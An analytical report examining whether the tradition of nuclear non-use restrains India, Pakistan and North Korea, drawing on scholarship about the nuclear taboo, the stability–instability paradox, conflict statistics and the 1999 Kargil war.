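# Whether the tradition of nuclear non-use binds India, Pakistan and North Korea

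## What the non-use tradition is and which states came to it late

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This record, 81 years long in 2026, is the tradition of non-use. Many informed people in the early decades did not expect it. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

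Many scholars attribute part of the record of nuclear non-use to a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what states may and may not do. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) dates the norm's growth to the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric nuclear tests and memories of Hiroshima reminded leaders and publics that these weapons were unlike others. India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons later. They have not used them either, but that alone does not show that the norm restrains them. All three face enemies that could retaliate, directly or through an ally, and stronger states have pressured them.

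### A pattern, a belief and a fear

The tradition of non-use is a pattern of conduct, while the nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong or unacceptable. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), a study centred on American decisions, Nina Tannenwald distinguishes the two because a pattern can exist without anyone feeling bound by it. A single nuclear attack would end the tradition by definition, but the belief might survive, much as people still think murder is wrong after a murder.

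First use means being the first to use a nuclear weapon in a conflict, whatever the weapon's size or target, so even a small warhead fired at a tank column in an empty desert counts. A strike ordered in error also counts. In a 2021 essay for the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, Tannenwald gives the example of Pakistani forces who fire a battlefield nuclear weapon because they wrongly believe that India is overrunning them. Tests and threats are not use, so a state can threaten its neighbours for years without breaking the tradition, though a threat of first use is a threat to violate the taboo.

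Deterrence is restraint out of fear of retaliation. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, point out that it requires retaliation to hurt enough and the attacker to think it likely enough, two conditions that scholars often conflate. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation threatened severe harm, but critics doubted that any president would carry it out, because doing so could mean national suicide.

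Suppose an enemy tank division breaks through and a general asks the prime minister for one small nuclear strike to stop it. The enemy also has nuclear weapons. The prime minister might refuse because he expects a nuclear reply on his own cities, which is deterrence. He might not want to end eight decades of non-use and show every other state that nuclear weapons can be used, which is respect for the tradition. Or he might think the strike would be monstrous, which is the taboo. There are also practical reasons to refuse, since the weapon might not be ready or might have no military use that day. In every case, an outside observer sees only that no nuclear weapon was used. Tannenwald concedes in the Stimson Center essay that taboo and deterrence "lead to the same outcome".

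Scholars try to separate the norm's effect from fear of retaliation by studying wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald lists the United States in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Fear of retaliation explains these cases poorly, but it cannot be ruled out entirely because, as Goddard and Larkin note, an opponent without nuclear weapons may have a patron that has them. Iraq in 1991 is about the clearest example because it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a small one used against its troops in the desert would have killed few civilians.

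India and Pakistan offer no case like that, since each faces a nuclear-armed opponent in the other. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has an American guarantee. So deterrence could nearly always explain why the late entrants have not used nuclear weapons, and a researcher cannot simply credit the norm.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so perhaps they avoided nuclear war only because they avoided war. Tannenwald treats this as a serious difficulty for any explanation of the Cold War record, including deterrence. India and Pakistan, by contrast, fought in 1999 and again in May 2025 without using nuclear weapons, so a general distaste for war cannot explain why they didn't use them.

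### Prudence or revulsion

T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) gives the more cautious account of the norm. It starts from a material fact, the weapon's horrific effects, which Hiroshima revealed and the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s made clearer. Using such a weapon would harm a state's reputation. Others would think badly of the state, misread its intentions and take its act as a precedent. Leaders who foresee these consequences hold back even from opponents who cannot retaliate. Paul calls this self-deterrence, a confusing name because no enemy's threat is involved. Each decision to hold back makes the next one easier, since later leaders inherit a practice and want to continue it. Prudence thus becomes what Paul calls an informal norm, an "accustomed obligation". He therefore uses "tradition" to mean more than the bare pattern of non-use.

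Reputation here means esteem. Deterrence theorists use the word to mean being known for carrying out threats, a difference that a reviewer of Paul pointed out in *Contemporary Security Policy*. The two can conflict, because a threat or even a strike may help a leader avoid looking weak but also make the leader look barbaric.

Paul also describes the tradition as partly an invention of the great powers that served their interests. A reputation for restraint helped the United States and the Soviet Union keep the peace between them and discourage other countries from building bombs. It also lent legitimacy to the major powers' monopoly on nuclear weapons. A government that was excluded from that monopoly for decades might reasonably be somewhat suspicious of the norm.

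Tannenwald (2005), *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, puts more weight on morality. She places at the core of the taboo the conviction that nuclear weapons violate two old principles of war: soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and destruction must be proportionate to the aim. Power politics played a part in the taboo's rise, but she gives much of the credit to a worldwide antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. They pushed for it against steady resistance from the United States, which wanted to keep the option of using the weapons. She quotes a 1955 press conference at which Eisenhower likened using nuclear weapons to using bullets. In this account, the norm did not simply serve powerful states, which makes it easier to see why a new nuclear state might accept it.

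She argues that non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, and that norms work by making some actions less likely and others more likely. Critics sometimes read her claim more broadly, but she does not hold that the taboo explains all or even most of non-use. She also argues that the taboo reinforced deterrence between the superpowers, because both sides came to assume that neither would use nuclear weapons early in a conflict.

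Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, objects to calling nuclear non-use a taboo. He argues that people do not discuss breaking real taboos, such as those against incest and cannibalism, whereas nuclear states write plans for nuclear use and have considered it in crises. Communities also punish people who break strong taboos, but no treaty among the nuclear powers outlaws nuclear use as such. Tannenwald grants that the prohibition lacks some features of a taboo, but she answers that it is one because people treat it as one. She adds that leaders were using the word in the early 1950s, before there was much of a tradition.

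This disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but some of it matters a good deal for the late entrants. Paul's norm restrains states from using nuclear weapons for anything other than what he calls existential deterrence, and it can give way under enough pressure. On his account, it does little to restrain a government that believes the state is about to perish. Tannenwald's prohibition covers any first use, including by an army facing defeat. Paul also thinks mutual deterrence may largely explain non-use between two nuclear states, and that the norm is only part of the explanation even when the opponent has no nuclear weapons. If he is right, the norm should have little effect between India and Pakistan.

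### Other people's disapproval, or one's own conviction

A norm can restrain a leader who does not believe in it. He may think a nuclear strike is justified but hold back because foreign governments or his own public would not forgive it, which Tannenwald calls an instrumental effect of the taboo. A leader may also refuse because he believes a strike is wrong, even if nobody would object, which she calls a substantive effect.

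Restraint that rests on others' disapproval should behave differently under strain from restraint that rests on conviction. The first kind depends on who is watching, how much they mind, and what they can do about it. It should weaken if the great powers stop minding, or if they become so dependent on the state in question that they will forgive it. Conviction needs no audience, but it is held by particular people, and a change of government can remove it. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2018) ties the norm's durability to whether moral or strategic logic supports it. The paper compares the nuclear norm with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and concludes that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think.

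Goddard and Larkin distinguish the conviction that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves from the conviction that killing large numbers of civilians is wrong. Bombing a city is wrong under either, but a commander who objects only to civilian deaths could talk himself into using an accurate low-yield weapon against troops. Goddard and Larkin add that leaders argue about norms as well as obeying them, and pick from several to justify what they prefer. A government could therefore defend a small nuclear strike as the humane choice.

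Fear of disapproval is not clearly an effect of the norm. If Washington threatens sanctions and Islamabad backs down, a sceptic can explain that as pressure from a stronger state, without any norm. The sceptic is right if Washington would have objected just as strongly to a conventional offensive. If Washington objects because the weapon is nuclear, the norm affects Pakistan indirectly, through Americans who hold it. That restrains Pakistan less than a Pakistani general's own conviction would, and only for as long as the Americans care.

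### What a norm would leave behind

Non-use alone proves little, so the case for a norm has to rest on other evidence. Tannenwald looks for it in what governments and leaders say, in institutions and agreements, and in how states arrange their forces. Four kinds of evidence bear most directly on India, Pakistan and North Korea, and each has an innocent or cynical explanation to consider before crediting a norm.

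| Evidence | What a working norm should produce | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Limits on first use; a small role for nuclear weapons in war plans | A strong conventional army, which makes first use unnecessary |
| Readiness of forces | Warheads in storage away from their missiles; a clear line between nuclear and conventional units | Fear of accidents, theft or a coup; immature technology |
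| Leaders' language | Moral terms, or appeals to the record since 1945; no talk of nuclear weapons as ordinary arms | Public relations for foreign governments |
| Reasons in private decisions | Rejection of nuclear use as wrong or disgraceful, even where it would help militarily | Very little, if the record is candid and nobody feared retaliation |

The last row is stronger evidence than the other three combined. The best single item in the American record may be a complaint by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. In October 1953, according to a record that Paul quotes, he told colleagues: "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Dulles had no motive to invent the taboo, because he wanted usable nuclear weapons and it was an obstacle to that policy.

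No evidence of that quality is public for the newer nuclear states. Tannenwald admits in the Stimson Center essay that the evidence on Indian leaders' private beliefs may be too thin to separate conviction from concern for reputation, and India is the most open of the three. Researchers have to rely on memoirs, interviews and public statements, mostly from people with an interest in looking responsible. Tannenwald advises watching the direction of change, because nobody can measure a norm's exact strength at a given moment. If a state drops a limit on first use or moves warheads onto missiles, that is evidence of change even when the starting point was unclear.

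### The states that armed late

India set off its first nuclear device in 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" (Sethi, 2024, *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*). It did not test again until May 1998, when it carried out five tests and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan responded with six tests of its own, beginning on 28 May. North Korea first tested in 2006.

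The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 does not recognise India, Pakistan or North Korea as nuclear-weapon states. It lets five states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament and forbids them to every other member. India and Pakistan never signed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Israel is also outside the treaty and has an estimated 90 warheads. This report does not examine Israel because it does not publicly acknowledge its warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and so has no declared doctrine to assess.

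Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, Pakistan about 170 and North Korea about 60. These figures are informed guesses based on visible forces and the amount of bomb material each state has probably made. The Federation of American Scientists also estimated 190 for India in September 2026, but that total includes 30 warheads for missiles still in production, according to *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (Telangana Today, 2026). The two estimates are not independent, because Kristensen and Korda also run the Federation's nuclear project. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) projects that Pakistan will have around 200 warheads by the late 2020s at the current rate of growth.

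Readiness is also changing, at least in India. Analysts long assumed that India kept all its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda now think it may have put a small number on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. By the test in the table, this is a small move in the wrong direction, but India could have made it to ensure that it can retaliate, without any weakening of the norm.

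### Too little time, or a norm ready-made

Coming late to the tradition could make it bind a state less or more. If a norm gains strength from years of practice, it should be weaker in the newer nuclear states, which have had fewer of those years. Tannenwald draws this inference in the Stimson Center essay and compares the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan rivalries at the same age. By 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, Washington and Moscow had survived the Cuban missile crisis, set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. President Johnson had told voters in 1964 that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another", and that doing so would be a grave political decision. By 2021, 23 years after their 1998 nuclear tests, India and Pakistan had also been through several crises, but these had not led even to talks on arms control or on a norm of non-use. Both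 also stand outside many of the institutions through which the older nuclear powers learned habits of restraint.

The opposite expectation is that the tradition would bind the newcomers because it was already established when they arrived. In the 1950s, American leaders still had to decide how to regard nuclear weapons, and several expected them to become ordinary weapons. By May 1998 the tradition was nearly 53 years old, and by North Korea's first test it was 61, so Indian and Pakistani leaders did not have to invent the idea that first use would be an outrage. A state outside the NPT also has a motive to show good conduct, since acting "responsibly" is one of the few ways it can earn acceptance. In 2010 India's prime minister Manmohan Singh signed a joint statement with President Obama in favour of strengthening the norm of non-use. One would expect this on the view that the tradition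 binds newcomers, but a government seeking acceptance would also sign such a statement whatever it believed.

If nuclear restraint develops over time, it should be weakest just after a state arms, whereas if new nuclear states adopt an existing norm, signs of it should appear at once. The first weeks after the 1998 tests in South Asia fit neither expectation well. India and Pakistan tested in the same month, but India pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan turned down an Indian offer to make the pledge mutual. Time since the tests cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both states. India had admittedly faced the question since 1974, and its stronger conventional army made the pledge easier to give.

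## The stability–instability paradox and limited war under nuclear deterrence

A state with the weaker army has good reason to reject a mutual no-first-use pledge, as Pakistan did in 1998. If its enemy believed the pledge, its nuclear weapons would no longer protect it from a conventional invasion. American strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave it its classic statement in a 1965 essay: "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith, *No paradox here?*, 2021). The idea that smaller wars become safer to start when all-out nuclear war looks very unlikely became known as the stability–instability paradox.

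### How stability could invite a war

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, traces the reasoning through Cold War Europe. Growing arsenals meant a nuclear war would be catastrophic for both the United States and the Soviet Union. An American president might still start one to save the United States, but probably not to save France or Germany, because the Soviet Union would retaliate against American cities. Soviet leaders could see this, and if they concluded that NATO would not escalate, only conventional forces would matter, and theirs looked stronger. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, against 28 to 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and 60 to 70 more in the western Soviet Union. Some scholars later questioned this superiority, but Nikita Khrushchev used the argument when he threatened Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

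"Stability" here has the narrow meaning of a low chance that conventional fighting will turn nuclear. Kapur points out that this chance depends on what leaders perceive, so it can change while the weapons stay the same.

The United States responded to the paradox by trying to make escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire, along with tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield) that NATO would either fire or lose to an invading army. It also planned limited nuclear strikes, which a president might be more willing to order than an all-out attack. These measures were meant to make first use more believable, which is the opposite of what the nuclear taboo requires.

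Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1980s, came to doubt that stability would make conventional war more likely. He wrote that an attacker could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith). Even an attacker certain that the enemy's leaders would never choose nuclear war must allow for a panicking commander or a false report. A norm can make leaders less likely to choose nuclear war, but it does much less to prevent accidents.

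### The arithmetic of a small attack

Suppose a limited attack gains a state 10 units of whatever it values, and nuclear retaliation would make it lose 1,000. If the chance of retaliation is p, the attack yields 10 − 1,000p on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 1 percent. At a 0.1 percent chance, the attacker gains 9 on average, and at 2 percent it loses 10. It is hard to see how any government could reliably tell such small chances apart, even though the difference determines whether the attack is worthwhile.

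If an attacker repeats the safer attack 20 times, and each attack independently carries a 0.1 percent risk of a nuclear reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98 percent. That is almost the same as the 2 percent risk of the single, more dangerous attack. A leader who judges each attack separately would reject the dangerous one but approve the 20 safer ones, and so run nearly the same nuclear risk. After 693 of the safer attacks, the chance of a nuclear reply would be about even. Stability makes each crisis less dangerous, but it reduces the total danger only if the number of crises grows more slowly than the risk in each one falls.

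Because the attack in this example is conventional, a nuclear reply would be a first use, which the taboo rules out. If both sides share the taboo, it lowers p, just as the defender's fear of a further nuclear exchange does. A drop from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would turn an attack with an expected loss into one with an expected gain. The more an attacker trusts that nuclear weapons will not be used, the safer a small war looks. A war that ends without nuclear use may therefore show that the norm held, but confidence in the norm may also have helped start the war.

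The result depends heavily on the two invented values, because the threshold is the gain divided by the cost. A leader who puts the cost at 100,000 would attack only if the chance of nuclear war were below 0.01 percent, and one who considers the loss unlimited would attack only if the chance were zero.

### When the attacker has the weaker army

By 2005 nearly every scholar who wrote on the subject blamed the paradox for the continuing violence between India and Pakistan, and the standard example was the Kargil war of 1999. Kapur noticed that they disagreed about how the paradox worked. Some said that small wars were possible because states feared nuclear escalation, and others said it was because they didn't. Only the second is the Cold War argument, and Kapur thinks the first is the one that fits South Asia.

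In Europe, NATO expected an attack from the Soviet Union, which had the stronger army and so stood to gain from a war that stayed conventional. In South Asia, Pakistan wants to change the territorial status quo but has the weaker army. In the early 2000s India had about twice as many active-duty troops and combat aircraft as Pakistan, and 1.7 times as many main battle tanks. Pakistan could match Indian forces near the border for the first few weeks of a war, but after that India could bring in troops from the rest of the country. If nuclear escalation had been impossible, India could have answered a raid in Kashmir with an invasion, so Pakistan would have had strong reason to avoid provoking India.

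Kapur argues that Pakistan grew bold because a full-scale war might well turn nuclear. That danger deterred India from invading and alarmed foreign governments, which Pakistan hoped would mediate over Kashmir.

The argument is easier to follow if we separate the chance that a limited attack leads to full-scale war from the chance that full-scale war turns nuclear. Suppose the limited attack still gains 10, the weaker state loses 200 in a full-scale conventional war, and it loses a further 1,000 if the war turns nuclear. The figures below are also invented.

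| | Escalation very unlikely | Escalation a serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a full-scale war turns nuclear | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that the stronger state responds with full-scale war | 50% | 2% |
| Weaker state's expected loss from attacking | 100.5 | 6 |
| Expected result after the gain of 10 | −90.5 | +4 |
| Overall chance that the attack ends in nuclear use | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The weaker state gains from a limited attack only when the risk of nuclear escalation is higher, because the stronger state then seldom dares to hit back in force. Kapur adds that this works only up to a point, since nobody would risk even a raid if it were likely to bring immediate nuclear use. Pakistan needed nuclear use to be unlikely at the start of a clash but quite possible if India expanded it.

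Trust in the nuclear taboo helps a strong attacker but can ruin a weak one. If India were sure that Pakistan would never use nuclear weapons first, Pakistan would lose its protection against conventional attack. A weaker state that wants to fight small wars therefore gains when its enemy thinks it is willing to break the taboo, whatever its leaders privately believe. Pakistan's nuclear threats and its later short-range nuclear weapons are poor evidence that its leaders reject the taboo, because a government that felt bound by it would have the same motive to hide the fact.

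Formal models support both versions. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) defines instability as one side or the other having an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, and finds that it sharply reduces the chance of conventional war, much as the Cold War argument would suggest. Robert Powell's 2015 model, as summarised by Bailo and Goldsmith, is closer to Kapur's argument. In it, a challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force raises both the chance of winning and the risk of nuclear war. That risk can stop a strong state from using its full strength, which helps a weaker opponent that cares more about the outcome. Powell gives India and Pakistan as an example.

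### Evidence from the people involved

Kapur relies partly on interviews from 2004. Benazir Bhutto, who first became Pakistan's prime minister in 1988, told Kapur that the ability to ward off an Indian conventional attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small uprising in Kashmir could draw the world's attention to the dispute. She also said that top army officers were convinced India could not respond with conventional war. Jalil Jilani, then a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, said that conventional conflict could always "get out of hand" and that recognising this had deterred India.

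Bailo and Goldsmith object to similar remarks by Bhutto that appear in a later article by Kapur. They argue that having a deterrent does not prove that it emboldened anyone, and that Bhutto was out of office during the Kargil war. The first objection is weaker against the remark about the uprising, because Bhutto draws the connection herself. But that remark is a hedged recollection, made 15 years after the events, by a politician describing decisions in which the army had a large part.

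The Indian interviews are more directly relevant to the norm of non-use. After 1999 many Indian policymakers came to think that Pakistan exaggerated the danger of escalation and that India could fight a limited war of its own. V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the Kargil war, said that "Kargil showed the way". George Fernandes, a former defence minister, reasoned that a nuclear exchange would kill part of India's population, whereas Pakistan might be "completely wiped out". A senior army officer said that many policymakers believed Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons until it was "half gone".

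They counted on Pakistan's fear of Indian retaliation, and none of them mentioned the taboo as a reason to expect restraint. An interview about strategy may not bring out moral language, but if Indian leaders had thought Pakistan shared the norm, this would have been a natural place to say so. Their reasoning is also much closer to the original paradox, because the state growing confident was now the one with the stronger army. Kapur did not think this confidence had led to more fighting by 2005, but it would help explain why India struck deeper into Pakistan in May 2025.

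### Ganguly's reply

Sumit Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008), argues that nuclear weapons kept the region's wars small. His main evidence is a comparison of India's conduct in 1999 and in 1965, when neither side had nuclear weapons. In 1965 Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and within about a week of the war's start the Indian army attacked across the international border and reached the outskirts of Lahore. India did this under an untested prime minister, with an army still recovering from its defeat by China in 1962, and against an opponent whose American aircraft were better than its own. In 1999 India had a stronger army, a more belligerent government and an angry public, but it kept the fighting to one part of Kashmir. Ganguly attributes this restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

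Much else changed in those 34 years, and Ganguly concedes that the conclusion rests on "a process of inference and attribution" because no clear public statement confirms it. Malik, however, told Kapur that India held back in 1999 mainly to win international support. Ganguly doubts that world opinion mattered so much to a government that had just defied it by testing nuclear weapons and was about to face an election. Bailo and Goldsmith compare the two accounts and judge that the available evidence cannot settle the matter. Even if Malik is right, world opinion was concerned with the crossing of a military line in Kashmir, so India would have been responding to ordinary outside pressure, not to the nuclear norm.

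Ganguly also questions whether the bomb made Pakistan bolder. Pakistan's nuclear capability grew from the late 1980s, but in the same period the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan ended, which freed fighters and resources for Kashmir. Indian misrule in Kashmir also provoked a local uprising in those years, which Pakistan could exploit. Any of these three developments might explain the increase in violence. Pakistan may also have been unable to control militant groups once it had armed them. Ganguly nevertheless accepts that nuclear weapons "may well have emboldened" Pakistan's leaders.

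Ganguly and Kapur later set out their disagreement in a joint book, *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb*. According to the publisher's description, Ganguly starts from how conflicts turned out and Kapur from the steps that led to them. Their claims are largely compatible, since nuclear weapons could have made Pakistan more willing to start small wars and India less willing to enlarge them, as in the right-hand column of the table above. They disagree mainly about how much of the violence would have happened anyway and how long India's restraint could last. Both attribute that restraint to fear of nuclear escalation, and neither relies on the taboo to explain it. Kapur's account is in some tension with the taboo, because India would have had little to fear in 1999 if it had trusted it to bind Pakistan.

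### Counting conflicts

Statistical studies try to estimate how much states would have fought without nuclear weapons, usually by comparing pairs of states year by year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) covers every pair in the international system and separates low-level disputes from war. Disputes and wars were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell steeply but the states took more risks in low-intensity disputes, roughly as the paradox predicts.

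Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that the 2009 study estimated nuclear pairs to be some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. If an ordinary pair of rivals had a 1-in-1,000 chance of war each year, a nuclear pair would fight about once in 2.7 billion years. Yet India and Pakistan went to war within about a year of their 1998 tests. Bell and Miller replicated the study and found that a computational error had hugely inflated the estimate. Using a different method that also accounted for earlier conflict, they found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, in wars or in low-level conflict.

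Earlier conflict matters because states often build nuclear weapons when they already have dangerous enemies, so pairs of nuclear states would fight more than average even if the weapons had no effect. The data are also sparse. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010. These pairs provide 1,115 yearly observations, compared with more than half a million for pairs without nuclear weapons, and 25 of the 44 had no recorded conflict. There are so few wars to explain that a change of method can greatly alter the estimate.

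Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think such states expand their interests after acquiring the bomb, and they reject the idea that it shields aggression against states with stronger conventional forces. That is a problem for Kapur's mechanism as a general rule, although Pakistan faces a nuclear opponent and may be an exception. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that even the increase in low-level conflict depended on including every pair of states and pooling very different pairs. With other ways of handling those differences, the emboldening effect was less robust, but a deterrent effect held up.

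In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 instead of all pairs of states. They found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in turning to violence, but that nuclear weapons made little difference to how often crises occurred. These findings fit Ganguly's view better than Kapur's.

### A test on three rivalries

Bailo and Goldsmith object that studies of all pairs of states give Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. They therefore studied individual rivalries using synthetic control. They compared each rivalry with a weighted mix of other pairs that had a similar history of conflict but did not both have nuclear weapons. This mix estimates what would have happened if the second state had never acquired nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, the mix was 56.5 percent Egypt–Israel and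 32.4 percent Greece–Turkey, with small contributions from two Latin American pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith scored conflict from 0 to 6 by its hostility and deaths, and averaged the score over five years.

They date Pakistan's nuclear capability to 1990, and after that year conflict between India and Pakistan jumped well above the twin's. They found no such jump between China and India after 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than the twin's, though they had only four years of data. Powell's model would have predicted more conflict there, since North Korea is the weaker side but has more at stake. Of the three rivalries, only the one between India and Pakistan, which was one of the two that had made the paradox famous, behaved as the paradox predicts.

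The positive result is also ambiguous, because the Kashmir uprising escalated and the fighters from Afghanistan became available around 1990. The twin has no equivalent of either event, so the method cannot separate their effects from the bomb's. The test also does not address Ganguly's main claim, because its scale treats all wars with at least 1,000 deaths on a side alike and so cannot show whether the 1999 war stayed smaller than those of 1965 and 1971.

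The North Korean result has its own gap, because the scale covered only North Korean and American losses. It left out the 46 sailors killed in 2010 when the South Korean warship *Cheonan* was sunk, almost certainly by North Korea. A state that wanted to exploit nuclear danger at little risk to itself would probably attack its enemy's ally in this way.

Studies of the stability–instability paradox may reach conflicting findings because of what they leave out. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies overlooked indirect conflict. They added a measure of it to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Such a measure captures Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir better than a count of clashes between armies does. But the finding does not show that Pakistan needed the bomb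 to wage indirect conflict, since it was already sending infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965, some two decades before it could have assembled one.

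## The 1999 Kargil war

In the winter of 1998–99 Pakistan again sent men into Indian-held Kashmir, as it had in 1965. This time many of them were regular soldiers disguised as militants, and both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The war that followed, named after the town of Kargil, lasted about two months. India won without sending its army across the Line of Control (LoC), the military line that divides Kashmir. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, even though it lost. Different people made these two decisions under different pressures, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

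### From the infiltration to the withdrawal

The two armies customarily left their highest posts in these mountains each autumn because holding them through the winter was so hard. Pakistan's army took advantage of this to occupy heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet above the road from Srinagar to Leh, which supplies the Indian forces that face China in Ladakh. Malik, in *Indo-Pak Security Relations in the Coming Decade*, dates the decision to soon after General Pervez Musharraf became Pakistan's army chief in October 1998, and puts the force at about 1,700 men of the Northern Light Infantry, spread along 160 kilometres of the LoC. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, gives only 800 to 1,000 Pakistani troops, supported by militants. The operation was already under way in February 1999, when India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore and signed a declaration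 of better relations with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif.

It is unclear how much Sharif understood about the operation. According to Dawn's *The making of the Kargil disaster*, the generals first briefed him and members of his cabinet when the first of its five phases was already complete. Their maps had symbols but no text and did not clearly mark the LoC. If Sharif did not realise that his army had crossed the LoC, he may also not have known what it was doing with its nuclear weapons.

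India discovered the intrusion in the first half of May, and Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. The former diplomat Rakesh Sood writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) that on 24 May the Indian government decided to use its air force but said explicitly that Indian forces would stay on their own side of the LoC. Two days later Indian intelligence intercepted a telephone call between Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff. The call showed that Pakistan's army had planned the operation. India later sent the transcripts to Sharif through a private channel and shared them with other governments.

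Vajpayee's order made the fighting harder because Indian infantry, attacking uphill against dug-in troops, could not cross the line to get behind them. By 28 May India had lost two aircraft and a helicopter. Malik writes that India used about two divisions and 250 artillery guns, and flew 1,200 fighter and 2,500 helicopter sorties. He counts 473 Indian soldiers killed and estimates Pakistan's dead at over 700. By the time Pakistan agreed to withdraw, he says, India had retaken nearly 75 percent of the ground, including every height that dominated the road.

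Pakistan was also failing to win support abroad. In June its foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, proposed a ceasefire and a joint review of where the LoC ran. India refused to negotiate until the intruders left. China advised both sides to return to their earlier positions, the G8 and the European Union told Pakistan to respect the line, and the US Congress began to consider a resolution against further international loans to Pakistan. That month Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, warned his American counterpart, Sandy Berger, that India could not hold back for long.

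Sharif then invited himself to Washington, although President Clinton had told him not to come, according to the historian Taylor Branch (quoted in Rediff 2013). They met at Blair House on 4 July. Clinton refused to mediate over Kashmir without India's consent, and he had a press statement ready that blamed Pakistan alone. Sharif gave in and agreed to "concrete steps" to restore the LoC. In return, Clinton promised little more than a personal interest in getting India and Pakistan to resume talks (Clinton 1999, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan*). The war ended on 26 July. In October, Pakistan's army overthrew Sharif and Musharraf took power.

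### The reported nuclear preparations

The best-known account of Pakistan's nuclear preparations comes from Bruce Riedel, a CIA analyst who was then on the White House staff and took notes at Clinton's meeting. In *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world*, a tribute written on the day Berger died in 2015, Riedel recalls that the CIA wrote in its top-secret daily brief on the morning of 4 July that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use. He calls the intelligence "very compelling".

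Riedel had given a longer account in a 2002 essay, which Rajghatta (2002) reported in the Indian press. In it, he said he had advised Clinton to raise the nuclear intelligence only when Sharif was away from his aides, especially his foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, whom the Americans believed to be close to Pakistani military intelligence. When Clinton raised it, Sharif "seemed taken aback and said only that India was probably doing the same". Riedel thought the army had probably acted without Sharif's knowledge.

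If Riedel remembers the CIA's brief correctly, it is better evidence than any memoir, because analysts wrote it for a president who had to act on it that day, before they knew how the war would end. But the public has only Riedel's description of it. The roughly 10,000 pages on the war that the Clinton Library processed for release in 2018 are all unclassified, and most are press guidance, news articles and letters to and from Congress. Outsiders cannot check what the CIA had seen, how confident it was, or whether any of its analysts disagreed.

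Sood suggests that American satellites may have picked up activity at a missile test range and at an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. Satellite images can show missiles and vehicles moving, but they would not easily show whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead, and they leave the purpose of the movement unclear. An army might bring out its missiles to fire them, to disperse them so that an Indian air raid could not destroy them all, or to frighten the Americans it knows are watching. A later report in Dawn said the missiles were readied against a possible Indian attack. Even such a precaution would have been dangerous, because India might have mistaken it for preparation to strike.

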